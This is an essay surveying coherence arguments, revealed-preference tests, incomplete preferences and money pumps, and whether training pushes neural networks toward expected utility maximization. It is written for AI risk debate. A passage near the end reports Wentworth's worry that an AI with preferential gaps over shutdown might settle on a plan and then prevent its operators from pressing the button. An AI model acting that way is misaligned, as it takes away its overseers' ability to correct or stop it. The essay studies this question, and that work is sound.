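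Restricting the domain also makes a utility function useful in practice again. Shah presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. A utility function over 100 outcomes replaces a list of 4,950 pairwise comparisons with 100 numbers, which also determine every choice between lotteries. The numbers help with prediction because outcomes recur. Cardiff, for example, has the same utility in the next choice as in the last one. A complete history of the world never occurs twice, so nobody can reuse the number assigned to it.

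### A test that purchases can fail

Economists face the same difficulty when they observe what a consumer buys and at what prices, and ask whether she maximizes a utility function over baskets of goods. Without further conditions, the answer is always yes, because a function that assigns every basket the same number fits any set of purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). So economists usually require that a basket with more of some good and no less of any other has a higher utility.

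That condition is enough for data to refute the claim. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and flour:

| | Price of apples, per kilo | Price of flour, per kilo | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 kg apples, 1 kg flour | 9 | 6 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 kg apples, 4 kg flour | 9 | 6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket for 6 and spent the remaining 3 on an extra kilo each of apples and flour. She chose the basket with 4 kilos of apples instead, so she liked it at least as much as this enlarged basket. If more is better, the week 1 basket therefore has a higher utility than the week 2 basket. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and again had 3 left for an extra kilo of each. By the same reasoning, the week 2 basket has the higher utility. These conclusions contradict each other, so no utility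 function on which more is better fits both purchases.

The general condition is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A consumer who buys one basket when another costs no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other costs less, she reveals that she likes the first strictly more. GARP forbids any chain of these comparisons that starts and ends with the same basket and includes a strict comparison. The example contains such a chain, made up of two strict comparisons.

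Anyone who maximizes a utility function on which more is better must satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising: whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, a continuous and strictly increasing utility function exists that fits all of them. GARP is therefore everything that this kind of utility maximization implies about such purchases. The proof that Dziewulski and colleagues give goes by way of numbers. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there is a utility $u^t$ for each basket $x^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each week, such that for every pair of weeks $s$ and $t$

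$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

Here $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ is how much more basket $s$ would have cost than basket $t$ at the prices of week $t$, and $\lambda^t$ converts money into utility. For the shopper, both cost differences are −3, so the inequalities become $u^2 \leq u^1 - 3\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \leq u^2 - 3\lambda^2$. These can't both hold, because each utility would have to be lower than the other.

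Suppose instead that she had bought the flour-heavy basket in week 1 and the apple-heavy one in week 2. Each week, the basket she bought would have cost 6 and the other 9, so she would have revealed no preference between them. The inequalities then have a solution in which both utilities are equal and each $\lambda$ is 1. From this solution, the theorem gives a utility function she could have been maximizing, the smaller of $2a + f$ and $a + 2f$, where $a$ and $f$ are the kilos of apples and flour. Many other functions would fit the same two purchases.

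A computer can check GARP quickly. Economists apply consistency tests to choices in experiments and to scanner data, as in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025). They can also measure how badly someone fails these tests. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring this by how much every budget must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The shopper's contradictions disappear when each budget is cut from 9 to 6, so her purchases are consistent with maximization to within a third of what she spent.

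The test assumes that the shopper has the same utility function in both weeks. If apples in week 1 and week 2 count as different goods, the two purchases can't contradict each other. The test also needs complete data. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) cites the economist Hal Varian's 1988 proof that GARP can fail to exclude anything when the observer sees only some of the prices or purchases. Finally, GARP applies to baskets that the shopper is sure to get. To test for *expected* utility, economists need choices under risk and further conditions, which several papers in the survey by Dziewulski and colleagues work out.

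### Does the argument start from a goal?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepts Shah's mathematics but thinks he refuted a claim that Yudkowsky had not made. On her reading, the coherence arguments assume that an agent is goal-directed and conclude that expected utility maximization is the right model of it. She thinks they were never meant to show that an intelligent system must have goals. Shah replied that people come away from Yudkowsky's essay and talks with the impression that it must, whether or not Yudkowsky intended this.

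Kosoy's reading fits at least one of the early texts well, since Omohundro's talk begins with a system that already has a goal. But under this reading, anyone who applies the argument to a neural network needs evidence about the network or its training to support the premise that it is goal-directed. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, looks for such support in a weaker form, arguing that coherence only has to make some behaviours more probable and doesn't have to exclude any.

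Kosoy also concedes that, without further constraints, calling even a goal-directed agent an expected utility maximizer conveys little. She thinks researchers should therefore look for the setting and assumptions that give the claim content. Afriat's theorem is a good example of such a result, though it relies on prices and budgets, which neural networks don't have.

### When the maximizer is the best model

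Fernandez agrees with Shah that being able to describe a system as a maximizer tells us nothing, but asks when this is the *best* way to describe it. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another contains a model of the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that scores highest on a function that rewards the robot's actual twitches. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. But a person trying to guess a chess program's next move does better by asking what would win the game than by working through the program's code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as a maximizer.

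Shah objected that many people have no better model of their laptop than that it wants something, and they would be wrong to infer that it will seize power. This counts against a version that Fernandez also gives, on which a system seems goal-directed to *you* if that is your best way of predicting it, but not against the version about the shortest program, because an engineer could predict the laptop accurately without mentioning any wants. However, there is no general way to compute the shortest program, and even to compare two candidates a researcher must already know how the system behaves in many circumstances. So the proposal gives "maximizer" a meaning that some systems fail to satisfy, but we can't use it to predict whether a future network will satisfy it.

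### Goals and errors

When a system fails a test such as GARP, a defender can still say that it has a utility function but pursues it imperfectly. People sleep through alarms and miscount their change, and we don't conclude that they wanted to be late or to lose money. But an observer who allows for errors must infer from the behaviour both the system's goal and how the system turns that goal into action.

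*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how badly inferring preferences from behaviour can fail. It represents a person's aims by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. The paper assumes that an observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely and can predict every action, so watching for longer would not help. The observer then looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

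Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no goal. Consider a woman who smokes every day. Among the descriptions that fit are these:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
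- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her smoke whatever she wants.
- She wants above all to avoid what she does, and always picks what she wants least.
- She values her health, but underestimates the danger and gives in to cravings.

All four predict every cigarette. Most people would find the last the most reasonable, and the obvious defence is that the others are contrived. Scientists avoid contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the rule precise by measuring a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

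By that measure, the contrived descriptions are among the simplest pairs that fit, at least in any programming language that can express operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" briefly. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and a few lines of code can construct any of the first three descriptions from the policy. The reasonable description, however, has to specify the size of every misjudgement in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that reasonable descriptions are more complex than contrived ones, but they leave the claim as a conjecture.

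Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour has a counterpart that attributes the opposite goal. The counterpart reverses the sign of the reward function, and its planner reverses it back before using it, so it predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the person by acting on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

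These results limit what Fernandez's proposal can establish. Suppose the shortest program that predicts a chess engine does search for winning moves. The description "it wants to win and plays well" is then no shorter than "it wants to lose and is perfectly wrong about how". Both predict the current engine equally well, but they differ about a more capable successor that no longer makes errors. Under the first description it would still win, and under the second it would lose. Anyone who argues that greater intelligence will remove a network's mistakes and reveal its underlying goal therefore needs a way to tell which parts of its present behaviour are mistakes, and neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity provides one.

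People nevertheless read each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", the paper's term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let us infer the rest. Their theorems also concern only behaviour. A researcher who could see inside a network that it assigns high scores to winning positions and picks the highest-scoring one would have evidence that a record of its moves doesn't contain.

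### What data can refute

Every network maximizes some utility function over complete histories, so no observation could refute the claim that a particular network does. Nor could any observation refute the claim that a network pursues some goal with some errors, if the errors may take any form. Data can refute claims like these only if the person making them specifies beforehand which outcomes have utilities, which changes in circumstances should leave those utilities unchanged, and how much error to allow.

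Suppose someone claims that a language model's choice between two job offers depends only on pay and hours, and that the model errs in at most one case in twenty. If the model often picks the other job when only the order of the descriptions changes, the claim is false, whatever numbers the researcher assigns to pay and hours. A defender can let utility depend on the order too, but each such change makes the claim compatible with more behaviours. If the changes continue without limit, the result is a function that assigns 1 to whatever the model did.

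## Do the coherence theorems show that a capable agent must maximize expected utility?

Once somebody has fixed which outcomes have utilities, "expected utility maximizer" excludes some behaviour. The coherence argument aims to show that capable agents will not behave in any of the excluded ways. It has two premises:

1. An agent that is not representable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy that some other available strategy beats.
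2. Sufficiently capable agents do not choose such strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently capable agents can be represented as maximizers. One strategy *dominates* another if it is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The trader who paid three units to end up with the item she started with chose a dominated strategy.

Writers on AI risk usually support the first premise by citing "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of these theorems establishes the premise.

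### What the cited theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The theorem doesn't cover trades or losses, so it doesn't show whether an agent that breaks an axiom is any worse off. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same form but start from different axioms, and neither covers dominated strategies.

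Dutch book arguments do concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a gambler is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 percent confident that it won't. She will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that returns £1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost her £1.20 and return £1. Agents are vulnerable to bets like these if and only if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and a related argument covers agents that update wrongly on new evidence. But as Thornley points out, these arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs. The gambler could repair her beliefs and still have preferences that no utility function fits. The argument also relies on part of expected utility theory, namely that she will pay for a ticket in proportion to her confidence.

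Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives two examples of serious coherence theorems, Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief, and involves neither preferences nor losses. The complete class theorem comes much closer to the first premise. Suppose a doctor has a patient with one of two diseases and can't tell which. The table gives the utility of each treatment:

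| | Patient has disease 1 | Patient has disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Drug 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Drug 3 | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between drugs 1 and 2 dominates drug 3, which looks like the cautious choice, because the coin toss gives 5 on average whichever disease the patient has. No maximizer would choose drug 3 either, because if $p$ is the probability of disease 1, drugs 1 and 2 have expected utilities of $10p$ and $10(1-p)$, and one of these is always at least 5. If drug 3 were worth 6 in both columns, no mixture of the other two would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a maximizer who thought the probability of disease 1 was between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, according to the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a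 probability above zero.

However, the theorem derives only the probabilities. It takes the utilities in the table as given, assuming that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences among the outcomes of each action in each circumstance. The theorem would not apply to a doctor with no view about how saving a patient's sight compares with saving the patient's hearing, because the doctor couldn't fill in the table.

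Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro leaves out completeness, so he treats any preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option. He also leaves out continuity.

### Were the theorems always conditional?

Several commenters on Thornley's post replied that none of this was new, since every theorem has assumptions and a plain-English summary omits some of them. One imagined an essay titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems", whose author notices that Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems has assumptions and then accuses everyone who has cited it of an error.

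Thornley answered that people can call whatever they like a "coherence theorem", but the first premise is still false. The critics are right that the title is misleading, since the theorems exist and have something to do with coherence. But the theorems assume complete preferences, so they support the premise only for agents whose preferences are complete. Anyone who uses the premise to predict what AI will do needs a separate reason to expect its preferences to be complete.

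Another objection was that nobody believes in perfect maximizers anyway. A very powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up, and the arguments about risk would still apply to it even though it would not strictly be a maximizer. A different participant answered that a clever enough adversary could still make such an AI lose something by steering it to that one matter, whereas Thornley describes an agent that no adversary can make lose, even in principle. If he is right, an agent could be far from a maximizer in everyday matters without being exploitable.

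### Indifference and gaps

Many economists hold that a preference is just a disposition to choose. On that view, completeness can seem automatic, because an agent that sometimes picks X and sometimes Y is apparently indifferent between them.

Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which can be distinguished by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first pot if it contains eleven. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the egg would need the same utility as the album both with and without the dollar, but she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

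*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) says that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that orthodox decision theory doesn't cover how people who have them should choose. Participants in the discussion of Thornley's post suggested ways an AI might come to have them too. Ranking every option might take too much computation, the AI might learn its preferences from people whose own are incomplete, or developers might train it to fall back on a default option in unfamiliar situations, whatever the alternatives.

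One sceptic thought an advanced system would work out whether it valued the egg or the album more, at least when the stakes were high. The sceptic found it unnatural for a system to split its choices evenly between the egg and the album, and evenly between the egg with a dollar and the album, yet always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. Researchers can test whether a network's choices follow this pattern.

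### A money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on such arguments. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows in advance that it will get two offers, first to swap A for B, and then to swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may make both. It then has A−, although it could have kept A.

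But its preferences don't require it to make either swap. The trader who goes round in a circle wants each new item more than the one she holds, whereas this agent could refuse either offer without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent earlier turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent has turned down A, so it keeps B rather than taking A−, which is worse than A.

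He also proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between X and Y. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by ruling out X as worse than A when the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y would then be worse than A too, and an agent that had foreseen a choice between two options worse than A would have taken A.

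The policy needed one repair. Suppose someone turns down £50 in favour of a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and a collector offers her £49 for it. The original policy forbids her to accept, because £49 is worse than the £50 she turned down, which is clearly silly. After a participant described a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. The ticket holder can now take the £49, since she missed out on the £50 through bad luck rather than a fault in her preferences.

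To follow the policy, an agent also needs a record of what it has turned down. A language model has one within a single conversation, but if the operator starts a new conversation between the two offers, the model has no record of giving up A.

### Gustafsson's argument that gaps are irrational

Gustafsson has a stronger argument, which Thornley reconstructs. It assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the agent chooses between B and A−, A is out of reach, so taking A− is not irrational. Yet making both swaps is irrational, since it leaves the agent worse off than keeping A would have. If every irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice, the mistake must be the first swap. So an agent holding A should always refuse to trade it for a choice between B and A−. Gustafsson uses this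 requirement to construct a second money pump, in which the agent's own preferences compel it to lose at every step.

Thornley answers that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction about how AI systems will behave. Treated as a prediction, separability would mean that advanced AI systems ignore whatever they can no longer reach, but an AI that follows Thornley's policy takes some of it into account.

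The reply shows that the first premise hasn't been proved, but it doesn't make separability unreasonable. An agent that obeys separability can forget its past and still choose well, whereas Thornley's agent has to treat the same two options differently depending on how it came to face them. If keeping track of this takes a lot of resources, capable agents might obey separability for practical reasons. That would be an empirical reason to expect complete preferences.

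### Would the agent gain by filling its gaps?

An agent with incomplete preferences might miss out on gains even if it can avoid losses. In 2019, John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences need not be a flaw, using the example of someone who won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and argue that the committee has a reason to make its preferences complete.

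In their example, John and David share a pizza:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 David and John hold a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat mushroom 20 times and anchovy 80 times, for a total utility of 260 for David and 120 for John. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain, but David's total would fall to 220. So they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/4. On average they now eat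 anchovy 80 times and pepperoni 20 times. David's expected total is 280 and John's is 140, so both are better off than with both vetoes in force.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this exists whenever one option is better than another and a third has a gap with both, as with Thornley's A, A− and B. Without such a trio, the options fall into ranked groups, and each group's rank can serve as its utility. They conclude that only a utility maximizer avoids dominated strategies.

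They present this as a sketch and list its problems. One problem is that the committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, though this could still describe a system whose preferences a designer or training process sets beforehand. Also, if the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no single contract that suits them all.

The veto rule is the weakest point. Thornley had already noted that an agent that trades only for something it prefers will miss sure gains. Suppose it holds A and knows it can swap A for B, and then B for A plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets the dollar. The veto rule causes this loss, but an agent that plans ahead can accept B on the way to something better than A. In the pizza example, someone who compared whole plans would prefer 80 anchovy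 and 20 pepperoni to 80 anchovy and 20 mushroom without deciding how anchovy compares with either of the others.

### Planning with incomplete preferences

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes this reply as a set of theorems. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, sets aside any that are worse than an alternative it had earlier, and picks freely among the rest.

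Petersen proves that the rule makes an agent with incomplete preferences opportunistic, even under uncertainty. If the agent chooses afresh at each step, the proof assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent works backward from its own predicted later choices. An agent that can't be represented as a maximizer can therefore avoid every dominated plan, which contradicts the first premise of the coherence argument.

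Wentworth objects that the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters for Thornley and Petersen's hope that gaps could help make an AI that lets people shut it down. Suppose an AI has a gap between plans in which somebody presses the shutdown button and plans in which nobody does. Wentworth worries that it would pick one kind of plan arbitrarily and then prevent its operators from changing the outcome.

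Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an onlooker can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay all along.

The mathematics supports part of each position. Suppose several utility functions together represent an agent's preferences, so that one option is better than another only if all of them agree. If no available plan, including random mixtures of plans, beats the chosen one on every function, then some weighted average of the functions ranks the chosen plan highest, as in the doctor's table. So Wentworth is right that an observer can describe any single run of the agent as maximizing one utility function. But the observer learns the weights only from the choice itself, and another run of the same agent may require different ones, so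 the function doesn't predict which plan the agent will pick.

The agent's gaps might still close as it turns down more options. After giving up A for B, it has to treat B as better than A−. Petersen calls this trammelling, and proves a limit on it for agents that discover choices they had not anticipated. If options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, the choice among the groups' best members stays open however many decisions the agent has made. For instance, if A and A− form one group and B another, the gap between A and B never closes, though the gap between B and A− may. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that no chance events occur between the choices.

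### Independence and continuity

Doubts about completeness also weaken the case for the other axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid those too.

Many people prefer a sure £3,000 to an 80 percent chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of £4,000 to a 25 percent chance of £3,000. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a 75 percent chance of nothing mixed into each option. Suppose a woman with these preferences holds a ticket that has a 25 percent chance of reaching a second round, where it pays £3,000. She pays £1 to swap it for a ticket with the same chance of reaching the second round but an 80 percent chance of paying £4,000 once there. If she reaches that round, she pays another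 £1 to swap back to the sure £3,000. She has then spent £2 to get the prize she would have won with her first ticket, and if she doesn't reach the second round, she has spent £1 for nothing.

She can protect herself by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, or by resolving in advance to refuse the second. But if she resolves to refuse the second, she will later have to turn down something she prefers, which an agent with gaps in its preferences never has to do. The argument for independence is therefore stronger than the argument for completeness, but it still doesn't prove that a capable agent must lose.

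According to Bales, no one has produced even an argument of this kind for continuity. Suppose an agent regards some outcome as so bad that it won't accept any risk of it in exchange for an ordinary benefit. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk, a 0.1 percent risk, or a risk as small as you like. Each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent isn't accepting a sure loss, even if its behavior looks foolish. Bales imagines an AI that gives infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A fraudster who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 would not necessarily succeed, because the AI would have to consider whether the £100 had a better chance of doing infinite good elsewhere.

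*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) gives a counterexample based on the same weakness. Somebody has secretly chosen a whole number, with no upper limit. A player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a number. If she names the secret number, she gets −1. Otherwise she gets 1. These payoffs only rank the outcomes, so −1 could be death and 1 a biscuit. Refusing is not dominated, because any number she names might be the secret one.

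Yet no expected utility maximizer would refuse. Let refusing have utility 0, winning $w$ and losing $-l$, where $w$ and $l$ are positive. Naming $n$ then has an expected utility of $w - P(n)(w + l)$, where $P(n)$ is the probability that $n$ is the secret number. The probabilities of the infinitely many numbers sum to 1, so some are arbitrarily close to zero. Playing beats refusing if the player names a number for which $P(n)$ is less than $w/(w+l)$. So refusing is undominated, but it doesn't maximize expected utility for any probabilities and any positive $w$ and $l$, even though the player's ranking of the three outcomes is complete.

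The example works only with infinitely many possible numbers. If the secret number came from a die and losing were ten times as bad as winning was good, a maximizer would refuse. *Let's look for coherence theorems* notes that the complete class theorem implies the conjecture for games in which only the first move matters, but leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

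One participant in the discussion replied that the definition of dominance is too strict, since someone who turns down every good bet merely because she could lose is surely doing something wrong. She may be, but calling the bets good already requires weighing outcomes by their probabilities, and a coherence theorem is supposed to show why an agent must do that.

### What it costs to be consistent

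The second premise, that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, has its own difficulties, but the way developers build advanced systems gives some reason to believe it. They put a great deal of work into making these systems capable, and they keep the versions that perform well and discard the others. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this process should remove the weakness.

Bales rejects the premise, because the drawbacks of behaving as a maximizer may outweigh the benefits. To be safe from every possible money pump, an agent needs preferences that are consistent across every choice it could face, but this consistency helps only when someone actually offers it a harmful sequence of trades. If a purchasing program loses £2 a day through inconsistent choices, and checking each choice against all the others would cost £20 a day in computing time, its owner is better off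 leaving it inconsistent.

A commenter on Thornley's post described the same problem in people. When the commenter asked people to score how much they valued various things, the scores were inconsistent, and improving them took so much effort that it was worthwhile only for large projects and organizations.

A defender can answer that the purchasing program maximizes expected utility once the computation it uses counts as part of the outcome. That may be true, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that its purchases fit a single utility function over goods, and they no longer do. According to Riley Harris's summary of Bales's paper, Bales also denies that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility lets us predict what it will do.

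### What avoiding losses does require

Petersen's proof that an agent can avoid dominated plans needs neither completeness nor transitivity, though his limit on trammelling assumes transitivity. The proof uses a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. When an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, the condition lets the chain lead back to its starting point only if the agent is indifferent at every step. This rules out the trader who goes in a circle but allows the gap between the egg and the album.

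The condition holds exactly when the agent's preferences have at least one *completion*, a ranking of all the options that agrees with every preference the agent has and fills in the gaps. An agent with gaps has several completions, and avoiding losses doesn't require it to adopt any of them. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that, under risk, if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms and keep the others, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of a single one.

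An agent with gaps in its preferences may still have to obey other rules. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left-hand box gives it an even chance of the egg or the album, plus a dollar either way, and the right-hand box gives it the same chances without the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent is rationally required to prefer the left-hand box.

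*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Thornley, Bales and Petersen to support the broader claim that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. The arguments about losses support the claim that it isn't necessary. If a network never accepts a sure loss, we can predict that it won't trade from the egg to the egg minus a dollar when it knows both offers are coming, but not whether it will take the egg or the album, or whether it will make the same choice next time.

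## Does training push neural networks toward maximization?

An agent can avoid every sure loss without being representable as an expected utility maximizer. Training might still tend to produce maximizers, though no theorem shows that it must. For that to happen, some causal process would have to detect and remove a network's inconsistencies.

### Grace's argument

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks the coherence arguments still matter. If the causes of behaviour inside an agent work against each other, the agent wastes money or effort by its own standards, so the agent or its maker has a reason to change it.

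She imagines a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if it really prefers better memberships and more money for its owner, and merely weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, then its preference for money gives it a reason to change how it decides.

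So two systems that behave alike today can behave differently later. Grace compares them to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace also guesses that removing such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting an exact sequence of red and blue balls. An agent also achieves more when it stops undoing its own work, like a company that no longer rotates between three chief executives with different plans.

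She doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made people consistent about risk. She also concedes that the coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because people can train a network without giving it preferences.

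### What could correct a network

The most obvious pressure toward maximization comes from gradient updates, the small changes to the weights that lower the loss or raise the reward. Suppose a network starts with ten units of money in a simulated market, and its reward is the money it has at the end. If it trades A for B, B for C and C for A, paying one unit each time, it ends up with the same item and only seven units, so the updates make those trades less likely. But updates correct only inconsistencies that lower the score on the training tasks. If the network would also make circular trades with items that never come up in training, the updates won't correct that tendency unless it shares a cause with one they do correct.

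The first stage of a language model's training can favour inconsistency. Suppose that in otherwise identical passages, 60 percent of writers choose tea and 40 percent choose coffee. A network gets the lowest average loss, about 0.67, by giving tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. If it gave tea a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be about 1.85. A network that learns to predict text therefore also learns to reproduce the disagreements among the people who wrote it.

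Developers also choose among finished networks, keeping the versions that do well in tests and with customers. This can remove faults that show up only in use, such as an assistant's tendency to waste its owner's money. Levine suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents well modelled as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to. But selection is imprecise. Picking the best of 16 versions supplies only four bits of information, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers, and an inconsistency survives if the version that has it is better in other ways.

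Developers also judge a network by whether it serves their own interests, not by whether its preferences are consistent. Grace gives the example of an AI that always values red balls more on Tuesdays and pays $15 for one, although its owner would refuse to pay $13. The AI's preferences are consistent, but the owner has good reason to change them.

Reasoning at run time can reveal inconsistencies that training did not remove. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts could add up the three gym offers and calculate that it is about to pay more for less, even if no training task involved a gym. But it has no record of its choices in other conversations, and the correction lasts only until the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it or trains the model on the transcript.

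Self-modification could remove the widest range of inconsistencies, because an agent that could test its own choices in many situations and rewrite its own weights might find every kind. Omohundro relied on it for this reason. Grace says the agent or its creator needs some machinery for noticing the incoherence, caring about it and making changes. Networks don't ordinarily rewrite their own weights, and even if one did, consistency would not determine which preferences it ended up with. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal puts a different item on top. Grace doubts that there is always a right way to make such a repair, and isn't sure that an incoherent agent should want to reform at all.

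### What consistency requires when only the end counts

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell work out which behaviour is inconsistent for an agent whose utility depends only on the final state. The agent makes a fixed number of moves, always knows what state it is in, and knows what each action will do.

Suppose the states are holding a cookie, a pizza or a carrot, with final utilities of 3, 2 and 1. At each move the agent can keep what it has or make one swap. It can turn a carrot into a pizza, a pizza into a cookie, or a cookie into a carrot. The value of a state is the highest final utility the agent can still reach from it:

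| | Two moves left | One move left | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pizza | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Carrot | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A carrot with one move left has a value of 2, for example, because the agent can still swap it for a pizza but has no time to get a cookie. Every entry before the last column equals the highest entry the agent can reach in the next column:

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s',\,t+1)$$

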